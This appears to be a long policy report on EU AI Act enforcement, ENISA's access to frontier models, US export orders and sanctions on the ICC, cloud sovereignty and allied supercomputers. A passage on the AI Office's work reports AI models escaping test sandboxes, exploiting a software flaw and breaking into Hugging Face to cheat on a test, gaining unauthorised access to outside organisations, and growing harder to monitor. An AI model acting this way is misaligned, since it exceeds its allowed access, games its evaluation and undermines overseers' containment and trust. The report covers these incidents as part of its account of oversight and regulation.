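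Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. Source code is the program that trains or runs a model, and it reveals little about how the model behaves without the weights. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is arguably broad enough to cover retraining the model or studying its internal activity on the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues propose. A developer could dispute that reading, and no court has ruled on it.

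The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, as the Chinese journalist 高雅 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still started on schedule.

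### Staff, contractors and computers

The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 developers, so it had roughly one person for each. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. Whistleblowers may be especially useful to such a small team, since an employee can report a skipped safety test that no outsider could detect by querying the model.

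The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, including tests of whether models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That would pay for a useful set of tests, but probably not for a permanent laboratory like Britain's.

Computers are a smaller problem as long as the Office tests models through an API, on the developer's machines. UK AISI took months to build its hardest cyber range, but running models on it cost little. The Office can avoid some of the preparation by using UK AISI's free testing software. It would need many chips only if a developer gave it the weights of a large model.

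An open letter from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warns of another weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much compute a company used and how its models scored in tests. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined the letter, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Office has the authority to request the underlying records, but people with the right training must then read them.

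### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA began trying to get access to Mythos before the Office had any of its enforcement powers. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the agency access by early June, but the US export order of 12 June took it away within days. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). She called for cooperation and announced no countermeasure.

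Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks for access. On 10 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives five months of talks in its headline but dates them from June in the text. The longer figure may include earlier talks about Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

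Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, nine days before ENISA received Mythos 5, but ENISA did not get the newer one. ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release only a week before. Both companies are American and face the same European law, so OpenAI was probably faster because of the companies' own release policies or their dealings with Washington. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have announced by early December that ENISA had received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

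### Using a model and regulating it

ENISA helps European governments prepare for and respond to cyberattacks, but it does not enforce the AI Act. A defender like ENISA wants a strong model to find weaknesses in European software before attackers do. It needs steady access with few safeguards limiting that work, and it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the supplier.

A regulator wants to know whether the developer described the risks correctly, whether the safeguards work and whether the company reported its accidents. To find out, it needs test records and staff interviews as well as the model, and it must be willing to reach conclusions the supplier dislikes. BDM appears to be mistaken in describing ENISA's access as falling under Article 55 of the AI Act. That article lists developers' duties, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. Regnier credited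 "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which also suggests a voluntary arrangement.

Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement with ENISA without breaking the AI Act, but it could be fined for refusing the AI Office under Article 92. ENISA's tests could still help the AI Office. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 was much better at breaking into networks than Anthropic had reported, the Office would have good reason to demand Anthropic's own test results.

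### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Those to the developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

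That question had become urgent over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. They had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

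In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem UK AISI had measured in its own tests. A government can ask these auditing questions without running the model.

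On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, the Commission had therefore used only the first of its four powers in these two cases, the power to request information. It had not publicly demanded access to a model, ordered a withdrawal or imposed a fine.

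Four months is not long for a new regulator, and reading the documents first is sensible, but the Office relies heavily on developers to tell it when something has gone wrong. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Independent experts who advise the Office told Virkkunen in October that many other incidents may go unreported.

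### Models that are not on the European market

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A developer does this when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the exclusion makes this less certain.

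Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test model as one that its developer had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview. A Commission official took the opposite view in the same report, comparing an escaped model to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The official said that the Office would not police ordinary testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The break-in at Hugging Face affected some of its European customers.

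The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this some support, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if the Office can look back at how a developer built a model that it now sells in Europe, and harder to reconcile if the developer never sells the model there. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the AI Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how it applies to unreleased models.

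One of the two models in the Hugging Face case was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling the same model in Europe when Sol escaped, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover it, and the Commission would not need the comparison with a virus.

Anthropic's models raise a different difficulty because the company sells some versions widely and restricts others. The table applies the Act's definitions to the main situations. Its judgements are tentative because the EU's courts have not decided any of these questions.

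| Situation | Example | Do the Office's powers reach the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer sells the model generally in the EU | Fable 5 | Yes |
| The developer restricts one version but sells another version of the same model in the EU | Mythos 5 | Probably |
| The developer supplies the model only to customers outside the EU | A future model kept for American organisations | Probably not |
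| A model under test escapes and damages systems in the EU | A test model that breaks into Hugging Face | Disputed |
| The developer uses the model only for its own research | A model that helps to build its successor | Probably not, unless it later reaches the market |

In the second row, Europeans could buy Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. The Act regulates models, whatever name the developer sells them under, so the Office could argue that the model behind Mythos 5 was on the European market from the day Fable 5 went on sale. It could then ask to test that model with the safeguards off. Anthropic might reply that the Office may examine only the version sold in Europe. This reply seems weak because the risks the Act covers include someone getting around the safeguards.

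ENISA's access slightly strengthens the Office's position, because supplying Mythos 5 to an agency in Greece could itself count as placing it on the EU market. Anthropic could argue, however, that a trial by a public body isn't a commercial supply.

The gap is therefore clearest for models that have no European version. These include the systems companies use internally to speed up their research, which were the UK AISI directors' main worry in their November letter. Someone who stole such a model could still use it to attack European networks, but the Office might have no legal way to access it beforehand.

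### When Washington forbids what Brussels requests

An American company cannot safely give a foreign regulator access that a US export order prohibits. The June order would have covered the AI Office and nearly all of its staff, and a licence would have been unlikely. A wilful breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company would almost certainly obey the US order and risk a European fine.

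The conflict did not arise in June, because the Commission could not yet enforce Article 92. It could arise now, since Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement and the AI Act has no express exemption for a developer that another country's law prevents from complying. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. A European court might well decide that a company with no lawful way to comply deserved a small fine or none, but the Office still wouldn't have seen the model.

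Documents would be easier to obtain. The June order covered the models themselves, so Anthropic could probably have answered questions about its risk assessments and incident reports if it left out technical details that US law controls separately. An export order could therefore stop the EU from evaluating a model but preserve much of its ability to audit the developer.

Other ways round such an order look unpromising. The Commission could appoint American citizens as its independent experts, since they wouldn't have needed a licence to use the models. In June this would have failed because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, but it doesn't cover US export controls on AI. Even if the EU extended it, a developer's European subsidiary could not hand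 over a model that its parent company keeps in the United States.

If the White House informally asked developers to keep new models from the AI Office, as it asked them in September to keep models from British testers, a company that complied could not tell a European court that US law had left it no choice. Washington would then have to issue a formal order, with the resulting publicity and possible lawsuits, or let the company cooperate. This may be the European statute's most useful advantage over the goodwill on which Britain relies.

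### Whether the size of the market gives Europe leverage

Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the Commission is confident the threat of large fines or even bans will make companies manage their risks. The reasoning is that a company that left the EU would lose its European customers to competitors, and a fine based on worldwide turnover could exceed its European earnings. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the law is strong enough, but he wants the Commission to give the Office the political backing, money and expertise to use it.

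Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, and both answered the Commission's formal requests. But this cooperation has required little sacrifice, since neither company has yet had to give up a product or open a model to the Office against its wishes.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the strongest tools in the Act, but points out that a developer can respond to one by saying it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Frequent releases make that easy, and Anthropic launched three versions of Mythos between June and November. A year-long investigation could end with an order to withdraw a model that nobody uses any more.

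Others think Europe is the dependent party. After the June order, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, said that Germany and Europe depended on the goodwill of the US government for the strongest models. Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a German think tank, called the order a political instrument. On this view, a regulator that presses too hard may receive fewer models. Developers have withheld models as a tactic before. In 2024 Meta kept a new open-weight model out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

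The AI Act is less likely to have kept ENISA from getting early access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro reported that Anthropic had also withheld the model from UK AISI, and Britain has no comparable law. American policy on who should test first, or Anthropic's caution about a dangerous model, explains both cases better. The June order likewise cut off every country, regardless of its AI regulations.

By November Britain had better early access to models than the EU. UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release without any legal right to do so, and the Commission had announced nothing similar. This is poor evidence that goodwill works better than law, because the Commission had not publicly tried to compel access. Britain also had three years of experience testing models, which gave developers a reason to want its help.

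Europe's leverage probably varies by model. Anthropic would lose a great deal of revenue if it withdrew Fable from the EU, but very little if it kept Mythos away from a few European agencies. The threat of losing the market is therefore weakest for the versions with the fewest safeguards, which are the ones safety testers most need to see. The Office could change this by treating Fable and Mythos as one model, so that Anthropic would risk its EU sales of Fable if it refused access to Mythos.

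## American cloud providers and the International Criminal Court

The US export order of June 2026 cut allied users off from two AI models but not from the cloud services that hold their email, files and test results. The best-documented case of American law affecting those services involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Most American allies are among its 125 member states, but the United States never joined. In 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and defence minister. The Trump administration responded by sanctioning first the Court's prosecutor, then its judges, and in October 2026 the whole institution.

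### The prosecutor's email account

President Trump imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 6 February 2025. Three months later the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, and that he could no longer use his British bank accounts. The report relied on Court staff, according to the passage quoted in De Martin's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025).

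Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the Court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June. The denial is about services to the Court as a whole, so it does not settle whether Microsoft closed Khan's own account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft did suspend the account after consulting the Court, and had since changed its policy.

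Microsoft's later evidence to the British Parliament left this unclear. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told a House of Commons committee in February 2026 that the decision had been the Court's, "not Microsoft's". Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record. Microsoft still maintained that the Court decides which of its own staff have access.

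It is well established that Khan lost access after the sanctions and that the rest of the Court kept its Microsoft services. It is disputed who decided to cut off his access and who did it. The accounts would be consistent if Microsoft told the Court that it could no longer serve Khan, and the Court then removed him to protect everyone else's service, but neither has confirmed this. For an ally worried about dependence, the answer matters less than the publicity suggests, because Microsoft faced penalties under American law if it kept serving Khan. The sanctions would therefore have had much the same effect whoever closed the account.

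Allied governments were slow to draw public conclusions from the case. In July 2025, British ministers answered a parliamentary question about what it meant for their own use of Microsoft products. They noted Microsoft's denial and said that further comment would be inappropriate (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

### What the Court did about its software

The Court depended on American companies for more than email. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info, describes how the prosecutor's office began moving its evidence to the cloud in 2022. The Court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence. The office also adopted eVault, a central evidence store from a Boston company, and a website that uses AI to help staff handle submissions from witnesses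 and governments. Microsoft helped build the system, and the European Union paid part of the cost. Herman von Hebel, who became the Court's chief administrator in 2013, said nobody discussed suppliers' nationality in those days.

In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a company that the German government owns. Three staff members told Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, that the Court made the change in 2026. The Court also moved to insurers and financial firms with no American presence. *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that its deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, called these preparations a "buffer" and that the Court paid staff months in advance in case payroll failed.

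Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported instead that Microsoft had left the Court. That claim comes from one defence lawyer, via the Russian state news agency TASS, and the staff accounts are better evidence. It is less clear whether the Court has replaced Relativity and eVault. Moving an evidence archive is much harder than changing word processors, because staff must show that no file changed in the transfer.

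The direct cost looks modest. The Russian trade site CNews, which also relies on TASS, reports in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) that the Court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside just over €1 million to keep its computer systems running, including the move away from American services. The Court may also draw on a €10 million contingency fund. A national government has far more staff and systems to move. The Netherlands is testing its own replacement for Microsoft software and expects a first release at the end of 2027 (Haslam, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*, 2026).

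### Sanctions on the whole Court

On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the Court itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to cripple the Court's "ability to operate". Eight allied governments, including Britain, Germany, France and Japan, objected in a joint statement. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reported that the sanctions cut the Court off from American technology companies and gave American firms six months to end their business with it.

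This seems to overstate the effect on software. The Treasury issued four licences on the same day. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that one allows transactions needed to maintain the Court's operations for 180 days, until early April 2027, and that another covers information technology. The Treasury notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), describes this second licence as covering "telecommunications and enterprise software". It has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the Court's software, according to Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet retelling a Dutch newspaper's report, so the details need some caution.

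The Court can therefore still buy American software, but only with the permission of a government that wants to cripple it. The Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time. It may have granted the licence partly for commercial reasons, since some governments had warned Washington that sanctions on the whole Court would also hurt American companies. Three of the Court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

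### Orders to stop serving and orders to hand over data

Sanctions are one of the two main ways the United States can act through a cloud provider. They bar Americans and American companies from providing services to a listed person or body. Companies that break the sanctions on Court officials risk a fine of $1 million, and individuals risk up to 20 years in prison. A legally separate European subsidiary usually falls outside these rules, but it may not be able to operate for long without its parent's engineers and updates.

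Companies with no American parent may also comply with US sanctions, because Washington can sanction anyone who gives a sanctioned person material support. CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court before the October sanctions. If that is right, buying from a European company was not enough to protect the Court. The EU could extend its Blocking Statute to forbid compliance with these sanctions, but Quell found it unclear whether the statute would cover the Court, which is an international body. A supplier might also accept a European fine rather than lose its access to dollars.

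The other route is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors still normally need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, to read the contents of a customer's files. American intelligence agencies have separate powers.

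A provider can ask a court to cancel a CLOUD Act demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's own procedure covers only countries that have signed a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while the EU is still negotiating one. Under European data protection law, a foreign court order alone does not justify a transfer of personal data, so a provider could face contradictory duties under American and European law.

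A sanctions order stops the service, so the customer notices immediately. The customer may not learn of a data demand, because the service continues and a court can forbid the provider to tell them.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senator Dany Wattebled asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and has to obey valid ones.

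French politicians treated the answer as a confession, although it only restated the 2018 Act. Amazon or Google would have had to give the same answer. The assurance that it had never happened is useful, but French officials cannot independently check it.

Customers who want to avoid American law have few large suppliers to choose from, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market. National markets can be concentrated in even fewer companies. In Britain, the competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of customer spending, while Google had 5 to 10%.

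### How sovereign clouds work

American providers have responded with "sovereign" clouds, which limit what the parent company can see or switch off. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it with staff based in the EU. Amazon says the service could keep running without a connection to the rest of the company, and that European staff have a copy of the source code.

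Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys and has staff in Europe supervise remote access by engineers elsewhere. In April 2025 it promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, for European partners to use if it lost the case.

In a third design, a European company owns the cloud and licenses American software for it. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's software, and so does Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German company SAP. S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, uses Google's.

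| Feature | Effect on the risk of disclosure | Effect on the risk of a cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres and staff in Europe | Small, because the CLOUD Act depends on who controls the data | Small, though local staff could keep systems going for a time |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Large for stored files, much smaller for data that the cloud is processing | None |
| A separate European company that the American parent owns | Uncertain, because a US court may decide that the parent still controls the data | Moderate, if the subsidiary has the code and people to carry on alone |
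| A European owner that licenses American software | Large, if the licensor has no access to the data | Moderate, because the software keeps running but updates may stop |

No single feature deals fully with both risks. A ministry that holds its own encryption keys can keep an American prosecutor from reading its archive, but it still loses access to the archive there if the provider ends the service. European ownership helps more with a cut-off, but cloud software needs frequent security fixes, and a copy of the source code is of little use without engineers who know it well.

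Encryption also protects AI work less than it protects storage, because the provider's machine must decrypt a question before the model can answer it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a sealed part of the processor. This makes it much harder for the cloud operator to spy, but the customer has to trust the chip's designer, usually Nvidia, AMD or Intel.

### European certification and cloud law

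France has the strictest rules among the large EU countries. Its cybersecurity agency awards a certificate called SecNumCloud, which requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may own no more than 24% of the provider individually and 39% together. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a service that runs on Google's technology, so a cloud can meet the ownership test and still depend on an American supplier for updates.

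France wanted similar conditions in an EU-wide certificate, which ENISA began drafting in 2020. Other governments feared higher prices and fewer suppliers, and the 2024 draft dropped the requirement for immunity from foreign law. EU countries had still not agreed on the certificate in January 2026, when the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. The proposal would handle political risk separately, by restricting suppliers from countries the EU considers a security concern. Chinese suppliers are the most likely targets, and the EU seems very unlikely to list the United States.

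In April 2025, the Commission also announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would aim to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and secure European cloud services for the most critical public uses. The Commission has scored bids for a €180 million cloud contract of its own partly on how exposed the services are to foreign law and how well they could run without foreign support. Purchasing rules can get a ministry to change suppliers sooner than a new law can, but they don't help private hospitals or power companies.

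The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has more practical effect. It requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. It also requires them to help customers switch to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans most charges for leaving. The switching rules would help a government prepare for a cut-off, but a transfer that takes weeks is of little help against an order as sudden as the one in June.

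### Confidential tests on rented machines

A national testing laboratory holds secret material, including test questions that developers must not see in advance, code for attacking networks and draft findings about companies. If the laboratory stores this material with an American provider but holds the encryption keys itself, the risk of exposure under the CLOUD Act is fairly remote.

The danger is greater once a test begins. To query a closed model, the laboratory has to send its questions in readable form to the developer or its cloud partner, even if the test software runs in a data centre in Paris. The laboratory can ask for a contract under which the developer keeps no record of the queries, but will find it hard to verify compliance. Questions therefore lose some of their value after one use, and a laboratory needs a steady supply of new ones. It can avoid the problem with an open-weight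 model by testing on its own machines or on a publicly owned supercomputer.

Dependence on American office software also affects regulators. The European Commission was using Microsoft 365 in 2024, when the EU's data protection supervisor found that its contract gave too little control over personal data. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission and Microsoft made changes. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, which the Commission's AI Office is now questioning. A regulator preparing a case against a company would ordinarily keep its notes off the systems of that company's shareholders. There is no public evidence that Microsoft has looked at the Commission's files, and doing so would be a ruinous breach of trust.

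### Who holds the logs after an incident

Suppose an AI agent working for a Dutch hospital breaks into another network. Investigators would need to know what the hospital asked the agent to do, which version of the model ran and what commands the agent issued. The hospital may have recorded some of this. The cloud provider has records of accounts and network traffic, and the developer may have the full exchange with the model.

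A provider's records can reveal a lot even without the customer's content. In 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) investigated using only its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without opening the Israeli defence ministry's files. It switched off some of the ministry's services because of what it found. The case shows that a company can constrain a government customer on its own initiative, but also that the company chooses which records to examine unless someone has the power to demand others.

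European investigators gained such a power in August 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation took effect. It lets prosecutors and judges order any provider that serves the EU to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, even if the data is stored abroad. But the regulation covers only criminal cases, and American law generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications directly to a foreign government that has no data agreement with the United States. Britain has such an agreement, which its police can use for serious crimes, but UK AISI is a research body and would still have to ask for data.

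A government can reduce this dependence cheaply by requiring its departments to record every query, answer and action, and to keep copies with a different supplier. These logs would not cover what happened inside the model or what other customers did. To investigate those, the EU's AI Office could demand the developer's records under the AI Act, if the incident concerned the developer's duties.

### Stopping a model and keeping it running

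A government can easily stop its own use of a hosted model by revoking passwords and blocking the connection. To stop everyone else's use, it needs a legal order against the provider, which is easier to enforce if the provider has data centres and staff in the country. A local American data centre therefore gives an ally some leverage over the provider, though it does little to protect the ally's data from American courts.

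Keeping a model running against the US government's wishes is much harder. The June order covered every foreign person, including a German company that Amazon owns, so a sovereign cloud in Brandenburg would have had no more right to serve the model than any other site. Anthropic could also have withdrawn the model, because a cloud operator that only hosts closed weights has no right to run them without the developer's consent.

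Sanctions could have a narrower effect, cutting off a single official from the tools they use for work. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's internet rules, from entering the United States. A visa ban doesn't require any company to stop serving him. But if Washington put a current AI regulator on the sanctions list that includes Khan, American developers would have to deny that person access to their models, though the rest of the office could probably carry on working.

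A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can move it to another cloud or its own machines if a provider leaves. The move would take time and might reduce quality somewhat, but the ministry would keep the model. The Court protected itself similarly by choosing openDesk, whose code anyone can run, though it had well over a year to prepare between the loss of Khan's account and the sanctions on the whole institution.

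## What allies can test on their own computers

A laboratory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission or a connection to the developer that the US government could cut off. It can retrain the model, examine the model's internal activity and keep test questions secret. Several allied governments now own computers large enough for this work. But their AI chips are mostly American, and the governments can't run the strongest models on them because the developers don't release the weights.

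### Britain's Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, on the edge of Bristol, is Britain's most powerful supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a general-purpose processor with an H100-generation AI chip. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that it ranked 11th in the world in November 2025. It holds only about 0.03% of the AI compute that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

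The Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The paper *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) estimated that electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years. The university runs the machine for the government through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing.

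The UK government intended Isambard-AI partly for safety research. It announced the project shortly before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the grant terms in University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* include support for research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised priority access to the taskforce that became UK AISI. In July 2025, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guaranteed the institute a dedicated share to use as it sees fit.

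The guarantee doesn't specify a percentage, so it is hard to judge how much safety research it will support. Running nonstop, the whole machine could provide about 48 million chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Researchers at the University of Bristol get around 5% of the machine, according to TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case*. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered scientists and companies up to 8 million chip-hours.

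A guaranteed share is valuable because demand is high. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said on the centre's *Node to Node* podcast in July 2026 that the machine is "full all the time now". The government can also pause other users' work for "urgent national requirements", and a dangerous new open-weight model would presumably qualify.

### What remains American

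McIntosh-Smith said countries should be able to produce and run AI themselves, partly because access to some of the latest AI models had recently been "suddenly switched off". Isambard-AI could keep an open-weight model running through such a shutdown, but it could not have run Fable 5 in June because nobody in Bristol had the weights.

Isambard-AI itself also depends on American companies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), based in Texas, built it and supplied the network that connects the chips. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page, which covers Isambard-AI and a Cambridge machine called Zenith, lists five hardware partners, all American: AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia.

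Germany and Japan have comparable machines. JUPITER, at Germany's Jülich research centre, is the EU's largest. The EU pays half of its budget of about €500 million, which covers construction and six years of operation. Japan's ABCI 3.0 belongs to AIST, a national research institute.

| | Isambard-AI (Britain) | JUPITER (Germany) | ABCI 3.0 (Japan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | July 2025 | September 2025 | January 2025 |
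| AI chips | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 6,128 Nvidia H200 |
| Builder | HPE (American) | Eviden (French) and ParTec (German) | HPE (American) |
| Network between chips | HPE | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Operator | University of Bristol | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | AIST |

JUPITER is the most European of the three. A French company assembled it, and the plans include a smaller section with processors from another French company, SiPearl. But its AI work runs on Nvidia chips, as does the Bristol machine's. Japan has moved towards American chips. Its Fugaku supercomputer, once the fastest in the world, used only Fujitsu-designed processors, but the planned successor will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia chips.

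Software is a more mixed case. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes a system made largely of open-source programs, some of them written in Bristol. Anyone can keep using and repairing such programs, even if their authors are American. But Nvidia's software for controlling its chips is mostly proprietary, and only Nvidia can fully maintain it.

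The centre presents its system as an alternative to dependence on foreign clouds, but STFC's April 2024 slides, *Isambard Cybersecurity & IAM* (2024), show that it managed its administrators' accounts inside Amazon's cloud. If it still does, an order to Amazon could lock the administrators out of a British public computer, at least until they set up another way in. UK AISI also seems to use Amazon's cloud for some of its work, since a job there calls for deep knowledge of Amazon's cloud security, according to Tech Nation's advertisement *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*.

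A US decision to stop supplying these machines would take effect slowly, as failed parts became hard to replace and security updates stopped. Updates matter more than they used to because exploitable bugs in supercomputer software now appear almost weekly, according to McIntosh-Smith. A laboratory could disconnect part of a machine from the internet and keep testing on it, but this would be much harder for a service with 4,000 users around the country.

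Ageing hardware is a more certain problem. In April 2026 Isambard-AI had the same number of chips as at its launch, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* aims for more British-designed equipment. Until British companies can supply large AI chips in quantity, Britain will probably buy most of the equipment for this expansion from the United States.

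### How much hardware an inspection needs

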